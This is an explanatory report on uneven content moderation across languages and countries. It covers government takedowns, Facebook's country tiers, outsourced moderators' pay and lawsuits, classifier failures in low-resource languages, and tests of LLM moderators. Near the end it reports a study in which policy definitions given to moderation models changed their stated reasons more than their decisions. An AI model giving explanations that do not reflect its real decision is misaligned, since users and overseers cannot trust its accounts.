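Much of the EU's pressure concerns how a platform handles complaints in general. In late November 2026, Meta avoided a fine by promising to make illegal posts easier to report, according to CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier* (2026). The EU's technology chief said people would no longer need up to 20 clicks to flag illegal content or defend their own freedom of expression.

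A fine can still push a platform to remove too much. If it faces a heavy penalty for leaving up an illegal post and none for removing a legal one, it has the same incentive in Berlin as in Delhi. The better protection in Europe is that outsiders can see more of what happens. Meta says its DSA reports count member states' requests about content that breaks either local law or the Community Standards, so they include the requests that its worldwide figures omit.

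### What the totals count

Meta restricted 27.1 million items worldwide under local law in the first half of 2026, nearly all of them in two countries.

| Country | Items restricted, January to June 2026 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 20.6 million | 76% |
| India | 5.44 million | 20% |
| South Korea | about 410,000 | 1.5% |
| All others | about 650,000 | 2.4% |

The worldwide total fell from 84.6 million in the second half of 2024 to 35 million in the first half of 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts it at more than 27 million for the second half of 2025. Meta attributes both drops to fewer automated geoblocks in Indonesia. In the first half of 2026, a further decline in Indonesia roughly cancelled out the surge in India, so the worldwide total barely changed.

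Meta describes automatic restriction under local law as uncommon, and it happens in only a few countries. India had become one of them by April 2026, according to a report in The Hindu that RSF's *India* quotes. But Indonesia and India together account for 96 percent of the restricted items. Meta may carefully review individual requests in most countries where it operates, but most of the posts it hides don't get that review.

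The totals are also a poor measure of government pressure. They count items rather than requests, so one order can produce thousands of entries if software finds copies. A post that Meta hides in three countries counts three times. The totals also include some restrictions that followed complaints from private citizens. They leave out requests that Meta refused, so nobody can use them to calculate how often it complies.

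Removals under the Community Standards are missing, as in the Saudi case, and so are ads and Marketplace listings. When an ad or listing breaks a country's law, Meta removes it worldwide under its advertising or commerce policies.

Changes to ranking probably don't appear either, because the posts stay up. Vietnam's demand about Threads was about ranking. In October 2026, India's technology ministry also advised Meta to ensure that its recommendation algorithms did not amplify one viewpoint disproportionately. Such demands leave no removed posts to count, and neither do the demands that governments now make about chatbots' answers.

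### Does one rulebook protect a company?

The companies claimed that a global rulebook protects them from governments, which was true only in a narrow sense. None of these governments is known to have made Meta rewrite its Community Standards, and the 77 Vietnamese pages stayed up. But users in India lost access to millions of items even though the global rules did not change.

Governments can pressure platforms with penalties that a rulebook can't protect them from. India could prosecute Meta's employees and take away the company's safe harbor. Vietnam could cut off Threads, Saudi Arabia could impose fines and criminal liability, and the EU could also impose fines. Market size adds to the pressure. About a billion people in India are online (Hairsine, 2026, *India tightens AI rules for social media platforms*), which makes the country very expensive to leave. A company's exposure depends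 more on whether it has staff in a country than on how many rulebooks it has.

Like Meta, X has a global rulebook, and the two are similar in structure. But X fought the Indian system in court, with little success so far, while Meta connected its software to the portal. Something other than the rulebooks must explain the companies' different responses, perhaps how willing their owners are to go to court or how much business each has in India.

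When a platform applies a single rulebook everywhere, one government's complaint can lead it to remove content in other countries too, as happened with the 92 Saudi items. Under separate national rules, Meta could have removed them in Saudi Arabia alone.

TikTok's old guidelines for Turkey are the better argument for a global rulebook. They banned far more than Turkish law did, and because TikTok had written the bans in advance, most of the removals needed no official request. When a company has no local rules, a government has to request removals, and its requests can be refused, published or challenged in court. Automatic blocking also weakens this protection, because a single request can now hide thousands of posts that no official has seen.

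## How were moderators and tools divided among countries?

At the end of 2019, Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) sorted the world's countries into four tiers to decide how much protection each would get around elections. It did not publish the ranking. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed it to US regulators along with many other internal documents, and news organizations obtained the redacted copies that went to Congress. Platformer's *The tier list* describes what the company's election staff announced at an internal meeting called the Civic Summit.

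| Tier | Countries | What Facebook planned to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Brazil, India, United States | "War rooms" that monitored the network continuously, dashboards of activity, alerts to local election officials |
| One | Germany, Indonesia, Iran, Israel, Italy | Similar help, but with fewer resources for enforcing the rules and for alerts outside the election period |
| Two | 22 countries | No war rooms |
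| Three | Everywhere else | Review of election material only if a moderator escalated it |

Facebook operated in more than 190 countries, so the bottom tier held about 160 of them. To escalate a post to more senior staff, a moderator has to recognize that it matters to an election, which requires reading the language and following the country's politics. Where Facebook had no such moderator, a tier-three country could have no protection at all.

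The company kept its criteria secret. Market size explains the top tier fairly well, since Brazil, India and the United States are all huge markets, but it doesn't explain Iran, whose government had blocked Facebook for a decade. Iran may have been included because of American political concerns, or because Instagram was popular there.

### A separate list for countries at risk of violence

In 2019 Facebook also began developing its approach to "at-risk countries", its term for countries where content on its platforms could contribute to offline violence. *Our Approach to Maintaining a Safe Online Environment in Countries at Risk*, a 2021 company post by two executives, Sissons and Isaac, outlines the process. Every six months, staff review long-term conditions, using more than 60 sources such as the Uppsala Conflict Data Program. They also consider current events, including elections and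 atrocities, and how central the company's apps have become to life in the country.

For countries high on this list, Facebook planned longer-term work, such as hiring people who knew the language and finding local partners. As a temporary measure during unrest in India, Myanmar and Ethiopia, it limited how many people saw posts that its software flagged as possible hate speech or incitement, while staff investigated. It sometimes did this even when the software rated a violation as unlikely. Sissons and Isaac give the example of a post with a 25 percent chance of breaking the hate speech rules, which Facebook might restrict less than one with a 50 percent chance. If the software's estimates are accurate, three out of four posts rated at 25 percent don't break those rules.

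The election tiers and the at-risk list were separate systems, and a country could get help through one and not the other. Myanmar was due to hold a general election in 2020 and was in neither of the top two tiers announced in 2019, but Sissons and Isaac mention preparations for a Myanmar election as part of their work on at-risk countries. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Facebook’s Content Moderation Failures in Ethiopia* combines the two systems and calls the United States, India and Brazil the three countries "most at risk". If the tiers ranked countries by risk, Facebook would have considered Italy more dangerous than Ethiopia, which the documents don't show.

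### What a high ranking was worth

Countries ranked high in either system did not always get help. Facebook tried to place language experts in its priority countries, but by December 2020 it had succeeded in six of the ten tier-one countries and in no tier-two countries. (Tier one had apparently doubled in size since the 2019 meeting.) Facebook rated Myanmar, Pakistan and Ethiopia among the countries at highest risk in 2020, but it had no classifiers to detect misinformation in any of them.

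An internal note on hostile speech in at-risk countries explains part of the delay. After Facebook made a country a priority, it typically took a year to build hate speech classifiers and improve enforcement. The note recommended building classifiers for countries with ongoing violence and relying on "rapid response tools" where the violence was temporary. This rule is sensible when engineers are limited, but it is hard to apply because nobody can be sure in the first week of a conflict whether it will last. The same team had recently had to respond to an election in India, clashes in Bangladesh and protests in Pakistan.

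Moderation had gaps even in India, which was in the top tier. Facebook employees studied how the Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh (RSS), a Hindu nationalist organization with ties to the government, used groups and pages to spread inflammatory content. They found that one user had generated more than 30 million views, and wrote that much of the content was never flagged because Facebook lacked classifiers in Hindi and Bengali.

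Facebook disputed this. Its spokeswoman, Mavis Jones, told Reuters that the company had used software to look for hate speech in Hindi since 2018 and in Bengali since 2020, and that in 2021 it added classifiers in both languages for incitement and violent content (the South African news site TechCentral carried the report). Both accounts could be true if the employees meant a different kind of classifier, or if the existing ones missed most of what the employees were finding.

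Politics was an obstacle in the RSS case, as well as software. The employees had not proposed the RSS for designation, a step that could have led to penalties, because of "political sensitivities". Facebook gave India a war room because the country was important to it, but that importance probably also made the company more reluctant to act against an organization close to the government.

Facebook was short of human reviewers too. In May 2019 an internal note, "Maximizing the Value of Human Review," announced new hurdles for users who wanted to report hate speech. Facebook would also automatically close some reports if few people had seen the post or the problem was not severe. The author argued that reviewers found no violation in 75 percent of hate speech reports and could better spend their time looking for worse posts.

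The note also gave a financial reason. Facebook had spent its budget for outside reviewers too quickly that year and would have to cut capacity by becoming more efficient and not replacing some of the people who left.

The efficiency argument works best in English, where classifiers can find the worse posts for reviewers to look at. In a language without a classifier, user reports may be the main way Facebook learns of a problem, and making them harder to file removes information that Facebook can't get elsewhere. The 75 percent figure also depends on reviewers judging reports correctly. A reviewer who has never heard a reported slur will probably find no violation.

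### Meta's defense

Miranda Sissons, Facebook's human rights director and one of the two executives behind the 2021 post, told Platformer that ranking countries followed the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under those principles, a company should weigh the scale and severity of a harm and whether it can design an effective remedy. Sissons added that Facebook had native speakers reviewing posts in more than 70 languages, while the United Nations has six official languages.

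The case for ranking countries by severity is strong, since dividing Facebook's staff equally would give Iceland as many people as Ethiopia. But a ranking only determines which countries come first when a company can't help them all at once, not how much the company should spend in total. Facebook cut review capacity in 2019 to stay within a budget it had set itself, so severity can't fully explain which countries went without help.

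Facebook told Reuters that it chose where to deploy AI based on the size of the market and the country's risks. Market size is reasonable to consider because a dangerous post can do more harm where more people see it. But using it puts small countries at a disadvantage, even when the danger to each user is greater.

The comparison with the United Nations is weak, because the UN chose six languages for its own meetings and documents, while Facebook invited people to post in whatever language they spoke. Reuters and the company gave these figures in October 2021:

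| In how many languages | Number |
|---|---|
| Users posted | More than 160 |
| Facebook offered menus and prompts | More than 110 |
| People reviewed posts | More than 70 |
| Users could read the Community Standards | About half of those with menus |
| AI searched for hate speech | More than 50 |

For dozens of languages, Facebook had thus translated its buttons but not its rules. It planned to publish the rules in 59 languages by the end of 2021 and in another 20 during 2022.

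A list of 70 languages also doesn't show how good the review was in each one. Arabic counts as one language, but according to an internal document, people from Yemen, Libya and the Gulf states were "either missing or have very low representation" among Facebook's Arabic-speaking reviewers. The company was always "playing catch up" with the dialects of several at-risk countries.

### The outside firms

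Most of the reviewers worked for contractors. An early observer of Facebook told Elswah and colleagues that the company first relied on college students. As platforms grew, they turned to large outsourcing firms, which already ran call centers and technical support in countries with low wages and weaker labor protections.

Elswah and colleagues found that four such firms dominated the work in the languages they studied. Teleperformance, which is French, and Majorel, from Luxembourg, served TikTok and Meta in Tunisia, Morocco, Kenya and Peru. Teleperformance later bought Majorel. The other two firms are American. Concentrix moderated for TikTok in Tunisia, and Sama for Meta in Kenya. The researchers could not identify any vendor for Tamil because the people they interviewed would not name one.

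*In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) reports that Sama's Nairobi office handled most of Facebook's moderation for Africa. Where a contractor had an office could matter as much as where the users lived. The Nairobi firms hired mostly Kenyans to avoid the trouble of visas. Contractors elsewhere also gave moderators posts from far away, so a Tunisian might get videos from the Gulf in an unfamiliar dialect. Kenyans reviewed English posts from the United States, Britain and Canada as well as Swahili ones, and moderators hired for Quechua also reviewed Spanish posts from across South America.

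The Tunisian moderators complained of receiving dialects they didn't know, and in Facebook's internal document, staff said too few people knew them. These accounts come from two kinds of source and partly from different platforms, so the mismatch between moderators and dialects was probably common in Arabic moderation and not just one contractor's mistake.

English skills influenced hiring even for moderators who reviewed posts in other languages. Applicants in Kenya had to pass an English test because the company's instructions were in English. Companies also relied on English skills when choosing people to review machine-translated Tamil posts. The translation might turn a caste slur into a harmless phrase, or a joke into a threat, and reviewers who didn't know Tamil could hardly account for such errors.

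Many applicants did not know what the job was. The advertisements offered "customer service" or "data annotation", and the contracts barred both the firm and the moderators from revealing which platform they worked for. Interviewers asked little or nothing about the region whose posts the applicant would judge. The training relied on Western examples, such as posts from the pages of American celebrities.

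Some firms set daily quotas and allowed moderators one hour of rest per day. Any break to recover from a disturbing video counted toward that hour, so a moderator who had used it all at lunch had no break time left. Elswah and colleagues argue that the distress affects accuracy. Companies also use moderators' decisions to train their automated systems, so if a tired reviewer in Tunis misjudges a Yemeni expression often enough, the software may learn to do the same.

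### Pay, and the lawsuits in Kenya

Moderators who reviewed Facebook posts in Nairobi say they earned about $2.20 an hour, while moderators in Europe and the United States earned $18 to $20. Muthoni (2026), *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, cites these figures from the moderators' court papers. The Nairobi figure is close to an Associated Press report of 60,000 shillings ($414) a month, quoted in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya appellate court rules that Meta can be sued in Kenya*. That is about $2.35 an hour for 22 eight-hour days a month. Prices are lower in Nairobi than in Dublin or Texas, but by much less than a factor of eight.

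Pay may also have differed by language within a single office. Telus, a Canadian firm that moderated for Meta in Barcelona, dismissed 2,062 people in 2025 after its contract ended. A minority union sued in September 2026 to have the dismissals canceled. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports that more than half of the workers had already begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination based on language and origin. The union calls the dismissals retaliation, but larger unions had agreed to the redundancy terms.

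The Kenyan cases began in May 2022, when Daniel Motaung, a South African who had moderated for Sama, sued Sama and Meta. He alleged human trafficking, irregular pay, union busting and inadequate mental health care. In January 2023 Meta decided to close Sama's moderation office in Nairobi, and more than 200 people lost their jobs. That March, 183 moderators sued. They claimed unfair dismissal and said Meta had told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire anyone who had worked for Sama.

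Meta's main defense was that it had no presence in Kenya and did not employ the moderators, but the courts have so far rejected it. Nothias recounts in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* that one judge called Meta the moderators' "true employer", partly because they worked in Facebook's own software. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeals in both cases, calling them "devoid of merit" in a ruling quoted by MyJoyOnline. Meta says it requires its partners to provide industry-leading working conditions. Meta, Sama and Majorel all deny the moderators' claims.

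These rulings decided where the moderators could sue, and left open whether their allegations are true. Settlement talks had collapsed in October 2023. In February 2026 a judge postponed rulings in both cases, according to Capital FM's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners* (2026). In April the court refused to throw out Motaung's amended petition and told Meta and Sama to answer it. Capital FM's *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) said a hearing date would follow. By April, Motaung had waited almost four years for a trial.

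Meanwhile, the work in Nairobi had shifted toward AI. Sama announced 1,108 layoffs there in April 2026 after losing a Meta contract (Capital FM, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*, 2026). By August, 30 former Sama workers had filed a new suit. Their job had included labeling video from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses to train AI models, and one of them says everything he saw on his first day was sexual. Odongo examined the affidavits, internal emails and confidentiality agreements in the court file for *The human cost of keeping social media clean* (2026). The workers want the court to strike down those agreements, one of which forbade them to discuss the company for five years after they left.

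The secrecy also harms users. Much of what outsiders know about moderation in Swahili or Maghrebi Arabic comes from moderators who talked despite their contracts. Ngugi (2026) reports in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* that The Oversight Lab, a group that works on accountability in Africa's technology sector, called in November 2026 for compensation, investigations of the companies and tighter rules for outsourcing. The most useful reform for users might be to give moderators the right to say publicly that a contractor has assigned them a language they can't read.

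### Moderators per user

In October 2021 Facebook had about 15,000 moderators and 2.8 billion monthly users, or one moderator for every 187,000 users. The company more often cited the 40,000 people it had working on "safety and security", or one for every 70,000 users, but that number includes engineers, policy staff and others who don't review posts. Both figures are five years old, and Meta has since begun replacing outside reviewers with AI.

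A worldwide average doesn't show how moderation differed between countries. Facebook declined to tell Reuters whether it required a minimum number of moderators for each language it offered. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish their moderator numbers by language, but only for the official languages of EU member states. That includes Maltese, which has about half a million speakers, but not Tamil, Swahili or Amharic.

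Ratios for a single country can mislead even more. The Council on Foreign Relations article counts five people for Ethiopia's seven million Facebook users, or one for every 1.4 million. It describes them first as employees of two fact-checking organizations and then as content moderators, but fact-checkers assess whether claims are true and don't work through a queue of reported hate speech. Counting only staff inside Ethiopia would also leave out the moderators elsewhere who reviewed Ethiopian posts for Facebook. One of the moderators suing in Nairobi says he watched videos of the war in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia.

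The amount of work per person is also uncertain. Elswah and colleagues cite an estimate that Facebook's 15,000 outsourced moderators reviewed about three million posts a day, an average of 200 each. The moderators they interviewed described daily loads of 700 to 1,000. Days off and posts that several people check would account for some of the gap. Moderators in the countries they studied may also have had much heavier loads than average, but this can't be confirmed from the estimate because it covers the whole company.

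A low-resource language needs more moderators per user than English to get the same protection. In English, software removes a large share of forbidden posts before anyone sees them, but in a language with no working classifier, people have to find nearly all of them. Moderators also need to read the dialect, because adding staff who can't would leave most of the mistakes in place.

### Why capacity came late

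More than 90 percent of Facebook's users lived outside the United States and Canada, but three former employees from its offices in Asia and the Middle East told Reuters that management had not treated moderation in their regions as a priority. Ashraf Zeitoon, who ran policy for the Middle East and North Africa until 2017, called the company's approach to growth "colonial" because it sought revenue without building safety measures. Former employees may have grievances, but the internal documents describe the same neglect.

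Facebook usually changed its priorities after a scandal or a crisis. A former employee said that the company increased its staff in vulnerable countries after UN investigators reported in 2018 on its role in spreading hatred of Myanmar's Rohingya Muslims. Haugen said that Facebook added languages to its moderation program "usually under crisis conditions". The US policy lead in CDT's Tamil research described a similar pattern and said that pressure also came from governments.

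Some countries remain short of moderators and tools partly because the shortage makes dangerous posts harder to detect. A company learns about these posts from its classifiers, its users' reports and reviewers who understand what they read. Where all three are weak, its statistics show few problems, so a manager comparing countries will see little reason to send help.

In January 2021, for example, an internal presentation found "a huge gap" in how users in Afghanistan could report hate speech in local languages. The Community Standards were not available in Pashto or Dari, the country's main languages. Many Afghans who saw a threat would have had to work out which rule it broke, and how to report it, in a language they might not read. Few reports from Afghanistan could mean that there was little hate speech, or that people could not report it.

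Elsewhere, a technical fault hid the text that accompanied some reported photos and videos, so a reviewer could see the picture but not the death threat written above it. Next Billion Network, a coalition of civil society groups from Asia, the Middle East and Africa, says it repeatedly raised problems with the reporting system. Facebook fixed the fault in 2020. Until then, some decisions to leave such posts up would have gone into the company's records as evidence that users' complaints were unfounded.

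When a crisis makes the need for moderation obvious, the company still has to hire people and train software. Facebook had no hate speech classifier for Amharic or Oromo in 2020, the year Ethiopia's civil war began. It said it had them by October 2021, almost a year into the war.

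## Why did automated moderation fail in some languages, and have language models fixed it?

By October 2021 Facebook had hate speech classifiers for Amharic and Oromo. Having a classifier does not guarantee good moderation, because a weak one misses much of the hate speech in a language and flags many harmless posts.

In a hypothetical example, people write a million posts in each of two languages, and 1,000 posts in each language break the rule against hate speech. The first language's classifier catches 80 percent of the posts that break the rule and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the posts that don't. The second language's classifier catches 50 percent and wrongly flags 2 percent.

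| Invented figures | First language | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts caught | 800 | 500 |
| Hateful posts missed | 200 | 500 |
| Harmless posts wrongly flagged | 4,995 | 19,980 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 14% | about 2% |

The second classifier judges 98 percent of harmless posts correctly, but nearly all its flags are mistakes because harmless posts outnumber hateful ones by 999 to 1. Let *p* be the share of posts that break the rule, *r* the share of those that the classifier catches (its recall), and *f* the share of harmless posts that it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are right, called precision, is then:

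*r* × *p* ÷ (*r* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

Hate speech is rare. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets in eight languages from a single day in September 2022. On average, 0.29 percent were hateful. At that rate, about 32 percent of the first invented classifier's flags would be correct, and about 7 percent of the second's.

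If the company lets the second classifier delete posts on its own, 40 harmless posts disappear for every hateful one. If the flags instead go to a reviewer who checks 1,000 items a day, the first language takes about six working days and the second about twenty. The company could also require a higher score before the software flags a post, which would spare harmless posts but let more hate speech through. The same software can therefore both over-enforce and under-enforce in the second language.

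### How a post gets the wrong score

To build a classifier, engineers collect posts, pay people to label the ones that break a rule, and split the text into small units. The software then learns which units tend to appear in posts with each label. Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 experts for *Think Outside the Data*. Most worked on Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic or Quechua. The experts described problems at every step.

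The text that engineers collect to train classifiers is often old or of the wrong kind. A researcher in Tanzania recalled that around Kenya's 2007 election people spread hatred with the Swahili word *madoadoa*, "spots". By the 2022 election they had switched to *sipangwi*, "I am not told what to do", from a popular song. A classifier trained on posts from the first election could easily miss the new phrase. Companies have relied on outdated Bible translations and colonial-era texts for Quechua. Elswah and colleagues heard that much of the Tamil training text comes from formal sources such as government documents and classical literature, written in a style that few people use for insults.

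Labels are unreliable when the people who assign them don't know the context. One company had Kenyan moderators label Swahili dialects that they did not understand. A researcher working on Tamil described "shuttlecock" as an insult for Muslim women who wear burkas. The researcher's team relied on feminist activists and survivors of harassment to recognize such terms.

Researchers with little money often use an existing tool to choose which posts people should label. A student in Kenya found that Google's Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity, did not recognize "dawg" as disrespectful in Kenya, though the word is friendly in the United States. If the tool scores an insult as harmless, the post may never reach anyone who could correct the mistake.

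Some companies avoid the shortage of labels by translating posts into a language they have better tools for. A representative of one social media company told Elswah and colleagues that it sometimes machine-translated Quechua posts into Spanish for review. Translation may remove the insult, as with machine-translated Tamil posts. The Swahili insult *madoadoa*, for example, becomes "spots" in English, which an English classifier is unlikely to flag. Swahili researchers also said that Google Translate handled an outdated form of Sheng, the fast-changing mixture of Swahili and English that young Kenyans speak, better than the current one.

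Translation also distorts the tests, because platforms often check their tools on examples machine-translated from English. A classifier can do well on translated American insults and still miss the ones people in Chennai or Cusco use.

Many users mix languages in a sentence or write their own language in Latin letters. Tamil speakers do both, and Arabic speakers have a Latin-letter style called Arabizi. A platform's software has to identify a post's language before it can pick a classifier, and it often gets this wrong. The post then goes to a classifier for the wrong language, even if the platform has a good one for the right language. Researchers said that language identification tools confused mixed Tamil and English with mixed Kannada and English, and Arabic with Farsi or Urdu, which use similar scripts. Some tools that researchers use to collect posts treat anything in Latin letters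 as English.

Inconsistent spelling also causes errors. Quechua is mostly spoken and has few fixed spelling rules, so the same word appears in many forms. In Tamil, *amma* means "mother" and *ama* means "yes", but people stretch both into *aammaa*, "mother" in some gendered slurs and "yes" to show enthusiasm. Software that standardizes spelling has to guess which word the writer meant. Some users also change spellings to get past filters, for example by putting spaces inside Tamil words or leaving the dots off Arabic letters.

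Software usually splits words in a way that suits English better than languages that build long words out of many parts. Common methods look for sequences of letters that occur often in the training text, which is mostly English. The Quechua word *rimanqakuma*, "they will definitely speak", has three meaningful parts, but software trained on little Quechua may split it into meaningless pieces. Another common step reduces words to their roots. A lecturer in Sri Lanka said that this step turned a Tamil word for nipples, common in sexual harassment, into the word for "sprout", which the classifier then ignored. A Quechua linguist whose team split words according to Quechua grammar reported much better results.

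Software could not rely on a Burmese word always being stored the same way. Computers store each character as a number, and Unicode is the international standard for assigning those numbers. For years, most people in Myanmar instead used a font called Zawgyi, which gave some of Unicode's Burmese numbers different meanings and stored characters in a different order. For example, one vowel sign that appears to the left of its consonant is stored after the consonant in Unicode text but before it in Zawgyi text.

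As a result, two posts could look identical to readers but different to software. Many Zawgyi posts would be nonsense to a classifier trained on Unicode posts, and the small supply of labeled Burmese was in effect split in two. Software can convert one system to the other, but it first has to identify which one the writer used, and a post of two or three words may not contain enough text to tell. Myanmar officially moved to Unicode in October 2019, more than two years after Facebook's failed attempt to filter "kalar".

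### Who holds the data

Shahid and colleagues argue that the usual explanation for these failures, scarce data, leaves out who controls the data and who pays to improve it. Users write huge numbers of posts in Tamil and Swahili every day, and the platforms store them, but the researchers who could label those posts often can't get them.

In 2018 and 2019, Twitter's free service for researchers did not include posts more than two weeks old. Meta later closed CrowdTangle, a tool for studying public posts, and TikTok opened its research service only to people in the United States and Europe. An employee at TikTok said companies had become more cautious about sharing data after ChatGPT came out, because they wanted the data for their own language models.

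Small firms told the interviewers that large companies wanted their tools and datasets only if they were free. The Quechua linguist said Google had proposed that the linguist's group work as volunteers. A former Meta employee said the company's safety team put the United States first because most of Meta's revenue came from Western markets.

In their 2023 commentary *Toward Better Automated Content Moderation in Low-Resource Languages*, Nicholas and Bhatia describe the same shortage as a free-rider problem. Any company can use a public dataset of, say, Bengali posts, so no single company has much reason to pay for one. Academics also have little incentive to create one. In a sample of 5,290 papers on language software, 311 mentioned English in their summaries and 27 mentioned German, the next most common language. Another 4,720 named no language, and such papers are almost always about English.

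The interviews are good evidence of how the tools fail but weaker evidence of why. Most of the experts were academics or worked at small firms, and they would benefit from more data and funding. Shahid and colleagues trace the failures to colonialism, which suppressed many of these languages and left them with less written text. That may well explain part of the original shortage, but 22 interviews can't separate colonialism's effect from present-day causes such as low advertising revenue. Market size doesn't explain every failure either. Facebook lacked a classifier for hostile speech in Hebrew during the violence of May 2021, although Israel is a wealthy country.

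Data from Tonneau and colleagues offer a test of the investment argument that doesn't rely on anyone's testimony. Twitter had removed only about 20 percent of the hateful tweets in their sample five months after they were posted. The removal rate did not differ detectably between languages, even though software detected hate speech especially badly in the non-European ones. Twitter seems to have made little use of the detection software that was available.

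But the same investment seems to buy less protection in some languages. In a simulation where software ranked tweets and people reviewed the top ones, about 1,000 moderators could prevent most engagement with hateful German tweets. Arabic tweets would have needed at least ten times as many moderators, partly because of their volume and partly because the software ranked them less well. The study supports Shahid and colleagues' argument about investment, but it covers one day on one platform, just before Elon Musk bought it.

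### What users reported

In a survey by Elswah and colleagues, 41 percent of the 562 respondents said that a platform had removed or restricted something they posted. The rate was 58 percent for Tamil, 42 percent for Quechua, 41 percent for Maghrebi Arabic and 22 percent for Swahili. All four are low-resource languages, so a shortage of data can't by itself explain the differences.

About two-thirds of all respondents had also reported other people's posts, and Tamil speakers were the most likely to say that platforms ignored their reports. Tamil speakers thus complained most about both wrongful removals and missed violations. The second invented classifier would produce this pattern, but so could government orders combined with too few moderators.

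About two-thirds of the Tamil speakers who gave a reason for their removals said the platform wanted to silence their opinions. They were guessing, and the survey didn't include a check of their posts. Digital rights groups in each region distributed the survey, so respondents were probably more politically active than a random sample would have been. The counts are also slightly inconsistent, because 251 people explained why a platform had restricted their content, but only about 231 had said that one did.

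### Giving the rules to a language model

According to Nicholas and Bhatia, companies generally trained a separate classifier for each language and each type of harmful content until about 2018. They then turned to multilingual models, which learn from many languages at once and use languages with more training text to fill gaps in those with less. Such a model can connect the Turkish words for "rain" and "umbrella" through their English equivalents, even if it never sees the Turkish words together.

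The same shortcut can carry over English associations that don't fit other languages. In English a dove suggests peace, but Basque speakers often use *uso* (dove) as a homophobic insult. The experts Shahid and colleagues interviewed had tried several of these multilingual models and found them poor at detecting harmful posts in their languages.

Alternatively, a program can give an LLM the written policy and the post together and prompt it to decide whether the post breaks the policy. The policy might define hate speech, list exceptions such as quoting a slur to condemn it, and include a few examples. The model returns a decision, usually with a reason, and other software removes the post, leaves it up or sends it to a person. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann and Turk, 2026) cites OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that anyone can download and run with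 their own policy.

LLMs could greatly improve moderation in small languages, because a classifier needs many labeled examples of each kind of violation, while an LLM may need only the rule. When Kenyans replace one coded insult with another, an employee can add a sentence to the policy the same day instead of collecting new labels and retraining a classifier. The LLM can also read a Tamil post without translating it first. The policy can include local facts, such as that *kalar htaing* is a Burmese word for a chair, or that khat is legal in Kenya but not in Tanzania.

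However, the model still has to understand the post. It was trained on the same small and odd collection of Quechua texts as the older systems, and giving it a policy doesn't improve its Quechua. Somebody at the company also has to know about a new insult before anyone can add it to the policy.

Neumann and Turk argue that a policy in a prompt can't fully govern a model's behavior, and that this would remain true even if models became equally good in every language. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested how moderation systems handle slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed. Only the systems that received their policy in the prompt could be steered, and even in those, adding explicit definitions changed the models' stated reasons more than their decisions. A user whose post is removed might therefore receive a clear explanation that had little to do with the removal.

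### Tests of language models by language

Newer models have improved in most of the languages researchers have tested, but not all. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) ran five freely available systems on test posts, written or checked by native speakers, in eleven languages. The posts included hateful ones with no slurs or swear words, and harmless ones that looked like hate speech, for instance because they quoted it to criticize it.

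Three of the systems were guard models, LLMs trained to judge whether text is safe. Two were from the Qwen3Guard family, and the larger had about thirteen times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The ranking score in the table is the chance that a system rates a random hateful post as worse than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column gives the accuracy of individual native speakers on the same posts, on a comparable scale.

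| Language | Hateful posts missed, small model | Hateful posts missed, large model | Ranking score, small | Ranking score, large | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 15% | 9% | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 19% | 9% | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| German | 33% | 16% | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Arabic | 50% | 63% | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 72% | 77% | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

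The larger model was much better in nine languages and barely better in Arabic and Hindi, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew. Qwen3Guard's developers report that it covers 119 languages. PolyGuard, the third guard model, missed only 16 percent of the hateful Arabic posts, but it also flagged 69 percent of the harmless ones.

Two of the three authors work for Tuteliq, a company that builds safety systems, so they have a commercial interest in finding weaknesses in existing tools. The guard models were designed to judge requests to chatbots, not social media posts. The Hindi result may not apply to posts in the usual Hindi script. The models are also small, and two were released in 2025, so their results don't show how well the strongest systems of late 2026 read Arabic.

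Sabadin and colleagues cite two other tests with similar results. Models' performance on AfriHate, a 2025 collection of posts in fifteen African languages, depended heavily on the language. Accuracy on SEAHateCheck, a 2026 test for Southeast Asia, was lowest in Tagalog.

Tonneau and colleagues tried a much larger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, on their ordinary tweets. It caught most of the hateful ones only by wrongly flagging a great many others. GPT-5.1 had no examples to learn from, and OpenAI has since released stronger models. The systems the researchers tested did especially badly in languages from outside Europe. They also did worse in English than in several other European languages, even though English has the most data.

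The older classifiers in the same study were better at ranking tweets than at classifying them. The 3.2 percent of tweets with the highest scores included about half of the hateful ones. A company with enough reviewers could have them read those tweets first. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that removing human reviewers would leave more hate online and delete more legitimate speech.

### Meta's switch to language models

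In March, Meta (2026) announced that it would use more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the new tools use LLMs. Meta says the tools work in the languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages.

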